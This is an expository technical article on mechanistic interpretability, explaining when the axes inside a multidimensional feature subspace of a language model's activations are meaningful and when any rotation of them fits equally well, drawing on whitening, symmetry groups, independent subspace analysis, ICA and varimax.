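# When a basis inside a multidimensional feature means something: rotational ambiguity within feature subspaces and what removes it

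## Feature blocks, coordinates and the question of a basis

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called the activation. Researchers treat this list as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the space has 768 dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, look for features in this space. Features are parts of the activation that vary with some property of the input, such as the language of a text or the weekday it mentions.

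In the simplest picture, each feature has one direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if the directions are almost perpendicular and few features are active at once. They call this superposition.

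Some features take more than one dimension to represent, and the standard example is the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the seven days in calendar order around a ring in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with Sunday next to Monday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show a cycle of days in layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A ring spans two dimensions, so a feature like this occupies a block, which is a low-dimensional subspace of activation space that carries one multidimensional feature.

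Finding a feature block also produces a set of axes for it, and people eventually name those axes based on the coordinates along them. The axes are meaningful in some blocks, but in others any rotation of them would work equally well, so the names describe an arbitrary choice of axes.

### The block model and how to fit it

The block model extends the sum of directions to a sum of block contributions:

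$$x = \sum_{g \in S} V_g z_g + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $d$ entries, and $S$ is the small set of blocks active on this input. $V_g$ is a $d \times k$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, $z_g$ lists the $k$ coordinates of the position inside block $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, add two conditions. Only a few of the many blocks may be active at once, and any unit vector in one block must have at most a small dot product with any unit vector in another. When $k = 1$ for every block, the model reduces to the older one, in which each feature is a single direction. The model is a working hypothesis, and Bhalla and colleagues explicitly do not claim that real networks satisfy their version of it.

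The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a corresponding direction vector and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the list, often the sum of the numbers' absolute values.

A ring suits this design badly. If only one direction can be active at a time, with either sign, the decoder needs 16 evenly spaced lines through the centre to come within 10% of the radius of every point on the ring, and 32 to come within 5%. Two directions that could be active together would reproduce every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove in general that the number of directions needed grows as the allowed error shrinks. They also show that extra directions can lower the penalty on absolute values even when a complete basis is already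 in place. On a circle of radius one, for example, the coordinates of a point halfway between two axes have absolute values that sum to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while a third direction aimed straight at the point needs a coefficient of only 1. Their proof covers this penalty but not the variants that keep only the largest few numbers. According to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, autoencoders trained on real activations cover a curved feature with many directions that partly overlap.

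A block-sparse featurizer replaces each single direction with a block of directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compute a coefficient vector $z_g$ for every block, and in two of their three designs they keep the few blocks where $z_g$ has the largest norm and set the rest to zero. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes the sparse autoencoder as the special case of block size one. On synthetic data with known curved features, Fel and colleagues' single blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of the feature they matched, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder.

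However, block-sparse featurizers don't reliably recover the number of blocks or their contents. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found features that split across two nearly perpendicular blocks even when the featurizer had exactly as many blocks as there were features. They also found up to three separate one-dimensional features sharing one three-dimensional block. A block with three unrelated features has a real axis for each, while a block with a ring may have none, but the featurizer outputs both in the same format.

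### One activation in two frames

A frame is an orthonormal basis for a block, meaning a set of perpendicular axes of length one chosen to write down positions. For example, a two-dimensional block in a three-dimensional activation space could have the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The coefficient vector holds an activation's coordinates relative to the frame. If the coefficient vector is (2, 1), the block contributes twice the first axis plus the second, or (2, 0.6, 0.8).

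Now turn the frame by 30 degrees within its plane and recompute the coefficients to match.

| | Original frame | Frame turned by 30° |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | (1, 0, 0) | (0.866, 0.300, 0.400) |
| Second axis | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (−0.500, 0.520, 0.693) |
| Coefficient vector | (2, 1) | (2.232, −0.134) |
| Contribution to the activation | (2, 0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0.6, 0.8) |

Coordinate 2 has gone from 1 to slightly below zero, and the activation has not moved. The matrix that converts the old coefficients into the new ones is

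$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.866 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $Q$ is orthogonal, meaning that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, so multiplying by it preserves lengths and angles. Multiplying the coefficients $z_g$ by $Q$ and the frame $V_g$ on the right by $Q^\top$ leaves their product unchanged: $V_g z_g = (V_g Q^\top)(Q z_g)$. The orthogonal matrices of size $k$ form the group O($k$), and "rotation" here means any of them, including reflections such as the one that sends (2, 1) to (2, −1).

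Fel and colleagues build their method around this identity. They argue that a penalty on the feature itself must have the same value in every frame, so it can depend only on the length of the coefficient vector. That length is 2.236 in both columns of the table, but the sum of absolute values is 3 in the original frame and 2.37 in the turned one, so an ordinary sparsity penalty would favour the turned frame for this point. The block-sparse objective has the same value in both frames, so the axes inside a trained block carry no information by themselves.

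### Covariance, whitening and identifiability

Covariance measures how two coordinates vary together. It is the average, over the data, of the product of their deviations from their means. Suppose a block takes four coefficient vectors equally often: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. The covariance is positive because the vectors vary more along the (1, 1) diagonal, where the variance is 4, than across it, where the variance is 1.

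Whitening is a linear rescaling that makes the coefficients uncorrelated with variance one. Here it halves the cloud along its long diagonal, which moves the four points to the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same points have coordinates (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41), which are also uncorrelated with variance one. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) show in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that every whitening transformation is one fixed rescaling followed by an arbitrary rotation, and that the popular methods differ only in how they fix the rotation. One method keeps the new coordinates as close as possible to the old ones, which gives the corners, while another puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first coordinate, which gives the points on the axes.

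Whitening also changes lengths and angles. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, can transform an activation without changing the network's output, provided the next layer's weights absorb the inverse. When Cain did this to a small digit classifier, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Orthonormal frames restrict this freedom to rotations by taking the lengths and angles of the original activation space as given.

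Cain calls whitened data isotropic. In the stricter sense that matters for axes, a distribution is isotropic only if every rotation leaves the whole distribution unchanged. The whitened square is not isotropic in this sense, because rotating it by 30 degrees moves its corners to new positions.

Something is identifiable if the data determine it, and identifiable up to a group of transformations if the data determine it except for a transformation in that group. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, define this by comparing true factors with recovered ones. Suppose the true coefficients are $(a, b)$. A method that always returns $(3b, -a)$, and so turns (2, 1) into (3, −2), has recovered the factors up to order and scale. The factors' names still apply once someone works out which coordinate corresponds to which factor. A method that always returns $(0.866a +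 0.5b,\ -0.5a + 0.866b)$ has recovered the plane perfectly but mixed the two factors in both coordinates.

The common score $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear fit explains, is 1 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The percentages above for block-sparse featurizers cannot distinguish one frame from another either, because they measure how well a block reconstructs its contribution, which is the same in every frame.

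Linear factor analysis is a well-known example from classical statistics. If the factors are standard Gaussian, any rotation of them gives a model with the same likelihood (*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025), so no amount of data can identify the original factors.

### What would make a name correct

In an idealised ring, the seven weekdays are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, and the first axis points midway between Saturday and Sunday. We then rotate the axes by the same 30 degrees as before.

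| Day | Coordinate 1, original frame | Coordinate 1, turned frame |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Sunday | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Monday | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Tuesday | −0.62 | −0.15 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| Thursday | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Friday | 0.22 | −0.29 |

Both columns describe the same ring. A reader who saw only the first would label coordinate 1 "weekend", but that label doesn't fit the second column, where Monday ranks above Saturday.

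"Weekend" accurately describes the first column. More generally, Chris Olah writes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that each point on a multidimensional feature defines a ray with a fixed meaning, but none of the infinitely many rays is privileged. Olah leaves open whether some set of directions is a particularly natural way to parameterise the feature. Naming coordinate 1 "weekend" usually implies that such a set exists and that "weekend" is one of the parts that make up the block.

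Checking an axis's name against more text does not establish that the axis is special, because a suitable description of a rotated axis would predict that axis's values just as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that predicting when a feature is active does not confirm its causal role, and that descriptions can score well on such predictions even for random structure.

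Most rotations move the four corners of the whitened square, so the distribution contains some information about direction, but not quite enough to determine a basis. The two coordinates are independent when the axes are parallel to the sides, and exactly one is nonzero at a time when the axes are turned 45 degrees to pass through the corners. Engels and colleagues accept either pattern as grounds for calling a feature reducible, that is, for splitting it into simpler parts. The data therefore narrow the choice to a few candidates, and choosing among them requires a stated preference for independence or sparsity. With a Gaussian block, the data do not narrow the choice at all. *DSReg* (2026) concludes that the identifying signal must then come from outside the distribution.

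The analyst's criterion may pick the basis. Fel and colleagues read their blocks with principal component analysis, which takes the direction of largest variance as the first axis, the direction of largest remaining variance as the second, and so on. This is a legitimate way to get a reproducible frame when the variances differ, as they did in the four-point cloud before whitening (4 against 1). The first axis's name then means only "the direction in which this block varies most on this data". On the idealised weekday ring, the name loses even that meaning because the variance is 0.5 in every direction, so the axes depend on sampling noise or on the software.

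The network's later computation can also single out a basis. Suppose a unit in the next layer multiplies the activation by the weights (1, 0, 0) and then applies a threshold. For the activation in the 30-degree example, the unit receives 2 in either frame, since the turned coefficients give 0.866 × 2.232 + 0.5 × 0.134 = 2. The direction that the unit reads is a fact about the network, and the frame only affects how an analyst writes it down. Elhage and colleagues described this kind of effect when they said that an activation function applied to each coordinate separately "breaks the symmetry" between bases.

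*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) whitens the activations, then uses the derivatives of the next layer's features to choose the remaining rotation, so that the axes line up with the directions that affect the next layer most. In a small image classifier, this gave sparser interactions between layers than principal components did. In two language models, one of them GPT-2 small, its features were no easier to interpret.

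An axis can also stand out for a reason unrelated to what the network computes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) observed enormous values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector that every transformer layer reads from and adds to. This was unexpected because layers read and write the stream only through full matrices, so its individual coordinates should have no special meaning. They measured kurtosis across the coordinates, which is the fourth moment of a centred variable divided by its squared variance and equals 3 for a Gaussian. It was far above 3, and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They then rotated the weights of a model whose normalisation step treats all orthonormal bases alike, and its loss barely changed, which shows that the forward computation did not depend on those particular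 axes. They tentatively suspect Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the basis in which the weights are stored.

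## Working out which rotations the data leave undetermined

An analyst who has found a block can observe its contribution to each activation, $x = Vz$. But for any rotation $Q$, the frame $VQ^\top$ with coefficients $Qz$ gives the same $x$, so collecting more activations alone can never rule out a rotation. That requires an assumption about how the coefficients are distributed.

### The symmetry-group rule

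Rotations are the only alternatives the analyst has to consider. Suppose another frame $V'$, with coefficients $z'$, produces the same distribution of $x$. Suppose also that the coefficients do not all lie in a smaller subspace, since the analyst could then drop a dimension. The columns of $V$ then span the smallest subspace that contains $x$ with probability one, and so do the columns of $V'$. The two frames therefore span the same subspace, which means that $VV^\top V' = V'$. Now set $Q = V'^\top V$:

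$$QQ^\top = V'^\top V V^\top V' = V'^\top V' = I$$

So $Q$ is a rotation, and $V' = VQ^\top$. The coefficients $z'$ have the same distribution as $V'^\top x = V'^\top V z = Qz$, so each alternative description differs from the original by a single rotation $Q$.

Which $Q$ remain possible depends on what the analyst assumes about the coefficients. If they assume nothing, every $Q$ in O($k$) remains. If they know the distribution of $z$ exactly, the remaining $Q$ are those for which $Qz$ has the same distribution as $z$, and these form the distribution's symmetry group. If they know only that the distribution belongs to some class, the remaining $Q$ are those for which the distribution of $Qz$ is also in that class.

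For example, suppose the coefficient vectors fill the strokes of a capital N drawn in a square. An analyst who assumes nothing can't rule out any rotation or reflection of the letter. If the analyst knows that it is an upright N, two orientations remain possible, because an N looks the same after a half turn. If the analyst knows only that it is an upright capital letter, four remain possible, because a quarter turn in either direction turns the N into a Z.

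Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, state the class version of the rule for restrictions on higher moments, and their two-dimensional example is short enough to work through. Let the coordinates be independent with mean zero, so that the mixed third moments $E[z_1^2 z_2]$ and $E[z_1 z_2^2]$ are both zero. Write $a = E[z_1^3]$ and $b = E[z_2^3]$. After a turn by an angle $\theta$, the mixed moments become

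$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,(b\sin\theta - a\cos\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\theta\cos\theta\,(a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta)$$

The squares of the two brackets add up to $a^2 + b^2$, so both brackets can be zero only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. If either $a$ or $b$ is nonzero, $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ must be zero, so $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Including reflections, eight transformations remain, which only swap the axes or flip their signs. If $a = b = 0$, as for any distribution symmetric about zero, third moments rule out no rotations and the analyst has to look at higher moments.

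The set of rotations that remains for a class need not be a group. If the analyst knows only that coordinate 1 has a positive mean, and the true mean is (1, 0), then a 60-degree rotation is possible, but applying it twice is not, because that would make the mean of coordinate 1 negative.

### Isotropic coefficients determine only the subspace

If the coefficients are isotropic, their symmetry group is all of O($k$), so even knowing their distribution exactly leaves every frame possible. Restricting the distribution to a class doesn't help, because rotating an isotropic distribution gives the same distribution, which is still in the class.

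The characteristic function shows directly what the data do determine. It is the average of $e^{i t\cdot x}$ as a function of the vector $t$, and two distributions with the same characteristic function are identical. For isotropic $z$ the average of $e^{i s\cdot z}$ depends only on the length of $s$, so it equals $g(\lVert s\rVert)$ for some function $g$. Hence

$$E\left[e^{i t\cdot x}\right] = E\left[e^{i (V^\top t)\cdot z}\right] = g\left(\lVert V^\top t\rVert\right) = g\left(\sqrt{t^\top V V^\top t}\right)$$

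The expression depends on the frame $V$ only through $VV^\top$, the projection onto the block, which is the same for every frame of that block. Independent Gaussian noise of known variance multiplies the expression by a factor that does not involve $V$, so it does not help distinguish between frames.

A distribution therefore has to be non-isotropic before it can have a preferred basis.

Which rotations are undetermined also depends on the position of the origin, because rotations turn the block about its zero point. A perfect ring centred at (3, 0) is not isotropic about zero, and only the identity and the reflection in the horizontal axis leave it unchanged. The data therefore determine the horizontal axis, but this axis points from zero to the centre of the ring and carries no information about positions around the ring. An analyst interested in those positions should subtract the mean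 first.

### Why an uneven distribution is not enough

Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, tested an algorithm that looks for mutually independent groups of coordinates, using blocks that are far from isotropic. The blocks were 50 independent two-dimensional sources, each spread evenly over the shape of a Latin or Greek letter, and they were mixed with a random 100-dimensional rotation. From 30,000 samples, the algorithm separated the letters with an error of 0.58%, where 0% is perfect separation and 100% is the worst possible.

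The algorithm recovered each letter at an arbitrary angle, possibly mirrored. The error score does not measure orientation, since it is zero whenever the recovered planes match the true ones. A person can set an R upright because they know the alphabet, but the algorithm uses only the assumption that the planes are independent of each other, which holds however a letter is turned within its plane.

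An uneven distribution can have one clearly identifiable direction and still not determine the axes. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (Chen, Hansen and Tong, 2026) models financial data as a mixture of independent blocks with heavy-tailed, asymmetric distributions. In each block, a vector $m$ gives the direction and strength of the asymmetry. In one example, $m$ is (0.40, −0.30). Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees changes it to (0.50, 0) without changing how well the model fits the data. The data determine the length of $m$, 0.50, and the direction of the asymmetry in the observed space, but not the two coordinates of $m$. The paper proves that the model allows exactly as many choices of axes as its symmetric version, because the unknown coordinates of $m$ rotate with the axes.

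An analyst can still use the asymmetry to choose a basis by adding the criterion that the first axis lie along it. This gives a two-dimensional block a preferred basis up to the sign of the second axis, but in a three-dimensional block it leaves the other two axes free to rotate around the first. Chen and colleagues instead fix the frame by a convention about the matrix that maps the blocks to the data. They point out that the reported coordinates are then comparable only between analyses that share the convention.

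Two reasonable criteria can also leave different sets of rotations undetermined for the same data. For the four equally likely corners (±1, ±1) again, requiring independent coordinates leaves the eight rotations that swap and flip the axes. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) studies a weaker requirement, pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one coordinate does not change the expected value of another. This requirement leaves 16 rotations, because it also holds after the square is turned 45 degrees. The corners then lie on the axes, and whichever value one coordinate takes, the other averages zero.

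Ribot and colleagues prove that pairwise mean independence usually fixes the axes up to order, sign and scale, and that dropping even one of its conditions usually leaves them undetermined. The square is an exception to the first result when the analyst uses fourth cumulants. The fourth cumulant of a centred variable with variance one is its kurtosis minus 3. Under pairwise mean independence, fourth cumulants determine the axes only if they differ between coordinates, and for the square both are −2. A uniform circle is a more extreme exception, because its coordinates are mean independent in every frame.

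### Isotropic blocks with and without independent parts

A block without a preferred basis may still have independent parts. By Maxwell's theorem, an isotropic distribution with independent coordinates must be Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

The proof in two dimensions takes a few lines. Isotropy makes the characteristic function depend only on the squared length of its argument $(s, t)$, so it can be written as $h(s^2 + t^2)$. Independence makes it a product of a function of $s$ and a function of $t$. Setting $t = 0$ and then $s = 0$ shows that the factors are $h(s^2)$ and $h(t^2)$, and therefore

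$$h(s^2 + t^2) = h(s^2)\,h(t^2)$$

A continuous function that turns sums into products in this way, equals 1 at zero and never exceeds 1 in absolute value must have the form $h(u) = e^{-cu}$ with $c \geq 0$. This gives the characteristic function of a Gaussian if $c > 0$, or of a single point at the origin if $c = 0$.

A Gaussian plane splits into independent coordinates along any pair of perpendicular axes, so there are infinitely many equally good ways to divide it. A uniform circle of radius one does not split along any axes. If coordinate 1 is 0.6, coordinate 2 must be 0.8 or −0.8, but if coordinate 1 is 0, coordinate 2 must be 1 or −1. Stretching or shearing the plane first doesn't help, because the circle only becomes an ellipse. Independent coordinates can take any combination of their individual values, so their possible positions form a grid or a filled rectangle, not a closed curve.

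Neither the Gaussian plane nor the circle supports any particular axis, so naming an axis "weekend" is equally unjustified in both cases. The analyst should still describe the two blocks differently. The Gaussian plane carries two unrelated quantities in unknown directions, while the circle carries one quantity that needs two coordinates.

### When the division into blocks is unique

Independent subspace analysis divides a random vector into groups of coordinates so that the groups are independent. The coordinates inside a group may depend on each other in any way. Independence between groups does not by itself determine a unique grouping. Three independent coordinates, for example, could form the groups {1, 2} and {3}, or {1} and {2, 3}.

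Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, removes this freedom by requiring every group to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear map splits off a lower-dimensional part that is independent of the rest. He states that a vector with finite covariance and no Gaussian part can be divided into irreducible groups in only one way, except that groups of the same dimension can change places and the analyst can apply any invertible linear map within each group. If the vector has a Gaussian part, the data determine the subspace it occupies but no division inside it, as Maxwell's example would suggest.

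Harold Gutch and Theis sketched a proof in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007). Chen and colleagues rely on their later treatment, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012). Szabó and Lőrincz note that whitening reduces the freedom within each group from all invertible maps to rotations. The remaining freedom is the same O($k$) that the rule gives for a free distribution, and it explains why the letters in their experiment were recovered rotated.

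Chen and colleagues argue that their blocks are irreducible because all coordinates in a block share one random scale. Extreme values therefore tend to occur together, even though the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the tail exponent is 4, the probability that two coordinates both exceed a large threshold $r$ shrinks like $r^{-4}$. For independent coordinates it would shrink like $r^{-8}$, so no linear map can split a block into independent parts.

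An algorithm that looks for independent coordinates can find the correct blocks and still return arbitrary axes within an irreducible block, which has no independent axes. Theis mixed a two-dimensional irreducible source with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard algorithms of this kind 100 times each. None of the runs recovered the original mixing matrix, though two of the algorithms, JADE and Extended Infomax, found the correct division into a plane and a line.

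The theorem's assumptions limit its use on neural networks. It requires an invertible mixing matrix, so the groups' dimensions cannot add up to more than the activation's, but under superposition they can. It also requires the groups to be independent, but weekday and month features presumably tend to appear in the same sentences. The theorem is safest to use within a single block that the analyst has already isolated. It guarantees that such a block, if non-Gaussian, has only one division into irreducible parts.

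Whether a block is irreducible also depends on which kinds of splitting the definition allows. Suppose a block takes the values (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 0.4 each, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) with probability 0.1 each. These four points are the corners of a square. The coordinates can be independent only if the points form a grid, which requires axes parallel to the square's sides. Along those axes, two opposite corners have probability 0.4 each and the other two have 0.1 each, so the coordinates are dependent and the block is irreducible by Theis's definition. Engels and colleagues would split it, because exactly one of its original coordinates is nonzero at a time.

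### Why a norm-only penalty cannot choose a basis

Block-sparse featurizers leave the axes of a block free by design, because their penalty depends only on the length of the coefficient vector. Any penalty that stays the same when the axes are rotated must depend only on length, since any vector can be rotated into any other vector of the same length.

Fel and colleagues derive such a penalty from a probabilistic model. Each block is inactive with probability $1-\pi$. When it is active, its coefficient vector falls anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ with equal probability. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the most probable coefficients minimise

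$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(R)\right)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\mathrm{vol}(R)$ is the volume of the ball. A uniform distribution on a ball is isotropic. The model thus specifies the coefficient distribution completely, and chooses one whose symmetry group is all of O($k$).

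The operations inside the featurizers have the same symmetry. One design shrinks each active block by multiplying its coefficient vector by $1 - \theta/\lVert z_g\rVert$, or by zero if that is negative. With $\theta = 1$, the vector (2, 1) from the earlier example becomes (1.11, 0.55). In the frame turned by 30 degrees, (2.232, −0.134) becomes (1.23, −0.07), which is the same point. An ordinary sparse autoencoder might instead apply a ReLU, which sets negative coordinates to zero. The ReLU would leave (2, 1) unchanged but turn (2.232, −0.134) into (2.232, 0), so its output depends on the frame.

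Some featurizers in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* weight reconstruction errors by how strongly those errors affect the robot's predicted action. This weighting could change which subspaces the featurizers learn, but it still leaves the axes within them undetermined, because the weighted error depends only on the reconstruction.

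Training ends with a particular frame, but that frame comes from the random starting weights and possibly from the optimiser, so it is not evidence about the feature. Any unevenness in the coefficients survives in the trained block, and the analyst can examine it afterwards with a criterion that does depend on direction.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a matching positive result for their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, which keeps the blocks with the largest norms. Its objective adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the sum of the singular values of each block's reconstruction map (the encoder followed by the decoder). The proof assumes an "idealized single-feature model", in which one feature is present at a time, without noise, and its activations are spread uniformly over a full sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of dimension $k \geq 2$. If the autoencoder may use one block per input,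 the block has at least $k$ dimensions, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $t^2/k$, then every global minimum of the objective sends almost every input to the same block, and that block's reconstruction map spans exactly the feature's subspace.

The theorem makes the reconstruction map unique, but it cannot recover a basis because its coefficients are isotropic. At the minimum, the map projects onto the subspace and multiplies the result by $1 - \lambda k/(2t^2)$. For a circle of radius one and $\lambda = 0.1$, every point is reconstructed at 90% of its original distance from the centre. The decoder can still use any frame of the plane, as long as the encoder rotates with it.

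Under the same assumptions, Dalili and Mahdavi also give a sample size sufficient to estimate the subspace from the second moments of the data. For a plane in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, about 530,000 activations guarantee an error below a tenth of the radius with 95% probability, but no number of samples would determine the axes within the plane.

The theorem requires the assumption of a full sphere. If the activations instead take only the values (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), with equal probability, one two-dimensional block and two one-dimensional blocks, one for each axis, reach the same minimum objective value of 0.19 at $\lambda = 0.1$, so the objective does not favor either. On a full circle, splitting gives a higher value because each of the two blocks has to cover both dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem does not cover inputs with several active features, and it concerns the best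 possible solution with unlimited data, not what training finds.

The free frame also affects how to read their experiments on GPT-2 small. These measure absorption, in which the main units for a feature are inactive and other units represent it instead. On a benchmark about the first letters of words, they score individual coordinates and find full absorption of 8.7%, against 21.4% for the best ordinary autoencoder. The training objective they analyse does not fix those coordinates, so a rotated but equivalent model could score differently. On ten families of concepts, including weekdays and months, they score each block's whole contribution, so the comparison does not depend on the frame. Mean absorption there is 23.9%, against 46.4%.

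### Symmetry groups of common distributions

The table below applies the rule to eight distributions in the plane, all centred on the origin. The middle columns give the rotations that remain undetermined if the analyst knows the distribution exactly, and the last column gives the frames in which the coordinates are independent. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides.

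The ellipse's axes reflect only a difference in variance, so whitening the data turns the ellipse into a disc with no preferred axes. The Laplace coordinates and the square already have equal variance in every direction, so whitening leaves their axes intact.

Neither heptagon has independent coordinates in any frame, whatever the probabilities of its corners. Independent coordinates would place the corners on a complete grid, and seven points can form one only if they all lie on a line. If the corners are not all equally likely, no rotation except the identity leaves the distribution unchanged, but a reflection can. For example, if one corner is more likely than the other six and those six are equally likely, reflecting across the line through that corner and the center leaves the distribution unchanged. If all seven probabilities differ, only the identity does.

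| Distribution | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Number | Frames with independent coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal variances | All of O(2) | Infinite | Every frame |
| Uniform on a disc | All of O(2) | Infinite | None |
| Uniform on a circle | All of O(2) | Infinite | None |
| Uniform inside an ellipse with unequal axes | Identity, half turn, reflection in either axis | 4 | None |
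| Independent Laplace coordinates, equal scale | Turns by multiples of 90°, four reflections | 8 | Original axes, up to order and sign |
| Square, four equally likely corners | Turns by multiples of 90°, four reflections | 8 | Axes parallel to the sides, up to order and sign |
| Regular heptagon, seven equally likely corners | Turns by multiples of 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°, seven reflections | 14 | None |
| Regular heptagon, seven different probabilities | Identity | 1 | None |

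## Finding axes when coordinates are independent or sparse

If a block's distribution is not isotropic, an analyst can look for its axes with a criterion whose value changes as the frame turns. The procedure has five steps:

1. Centre the coefficient vectors by subtracting their mean.
2. Whiten them, so that every direction has variance one and only a rotation remains unknown.
3. Choose a criterion that scores frames, for example by how independent or how sparse the coordinates are.
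4. Search over rotations for the frame with the best score, starting from several random frames.
5. Repeat the search on different samples of the data and check whether the axes stay in place.

Axes that are perpendicular after whitening may not be perpendicular in activation space. In the earlier covariance example, whitening moved the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the corners of a square. Undoing the whitening sends the axes parallel to the square's sides to the directions (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which are only 53 degrees apart. It sends the square's diagonals to the diagonals of the original cloud, which are perpendicular. Requiring an orthonormal frame in activation space therefore rules out the axes parallel to the sides.

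### Independent coordinates

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the observed vector is $x = As$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix and the entries of $s$ are independent. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which can only make coordinates uncorrelated. Comon proved that if at most one entry of $s$ is Gaussian, the data determine $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns. In a whitened block, $A$ is a rotation, so the data determine the axes up to order and sign.

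The proof uses a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich published separately in 1953. Under this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

Suppose the entries of $s$ are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the entries of $Qs$ are also independent for some rotation $Q$. If a column of $Q$ has two nonzero entries, the matching entry of $s$ contributes to two coordinates of $Qs$. Those coordinates are independent, so that entry of $s$ must be Gaussian. Every column of $Q$ except possibly one therefore has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The remaining column is perpendicular to the others, so it also has only one nonzero entry. $Q$ can then only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

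*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler proof that does not need the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If coordinates are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate, so its mixed second derivatives are zero everywhere. The converse also holds.

To find the axes, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, minimise the mutual information between the coordinates, which is zero exactly when they are independent. On whitened data, this is the same as minimising the sum of the coordinates' entropies, because a rotation does not change the entropy of the whole vector.

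Kurtosis is easier to estimate. Let $y = a_1 s_1 + \dots + a_k s_k$ be a mixture of independent variables with mean zero, variance one and kurtoses $K_1, \dots, K_k$, and let the squared weights add up to one. Then

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(y) = 3 + \sum_{j} a_j^4\,(K_j - 3)$$

An equal mixture of two variables with kurtosis 9, for example, has a kurtosis of 3 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 = 6. Mixing pulls the kurtosis towards the Gaussian value of 3, so an algorithm can search for the directions where kurtosis is furthest from 3. One version of FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, works this way. *ICA Lens* (2026) uses ICA to interpret language models without training another dictionary of features.

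### Sparse coordinates and varimax

Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1930s, when they began to summarise test scores with a few underlying factors. Any rotation of the factors fitted the scores equally well. Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the fewest nonzero entries in each row of the factor matrix. His proposal drew "a storm of protest from the statisticians" (Rohe and Zeng, 2020, *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*). In 1956 Anderson and Rubin made the objection precise for Gaussian factors.

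Thurstone checked each solution by plotting pairs of factors. In a convincing plot, most points lie near the origin or along two streaks that radiate from it, and the axes follow the streaks. Thurstone also drew a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle and wrote that it "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

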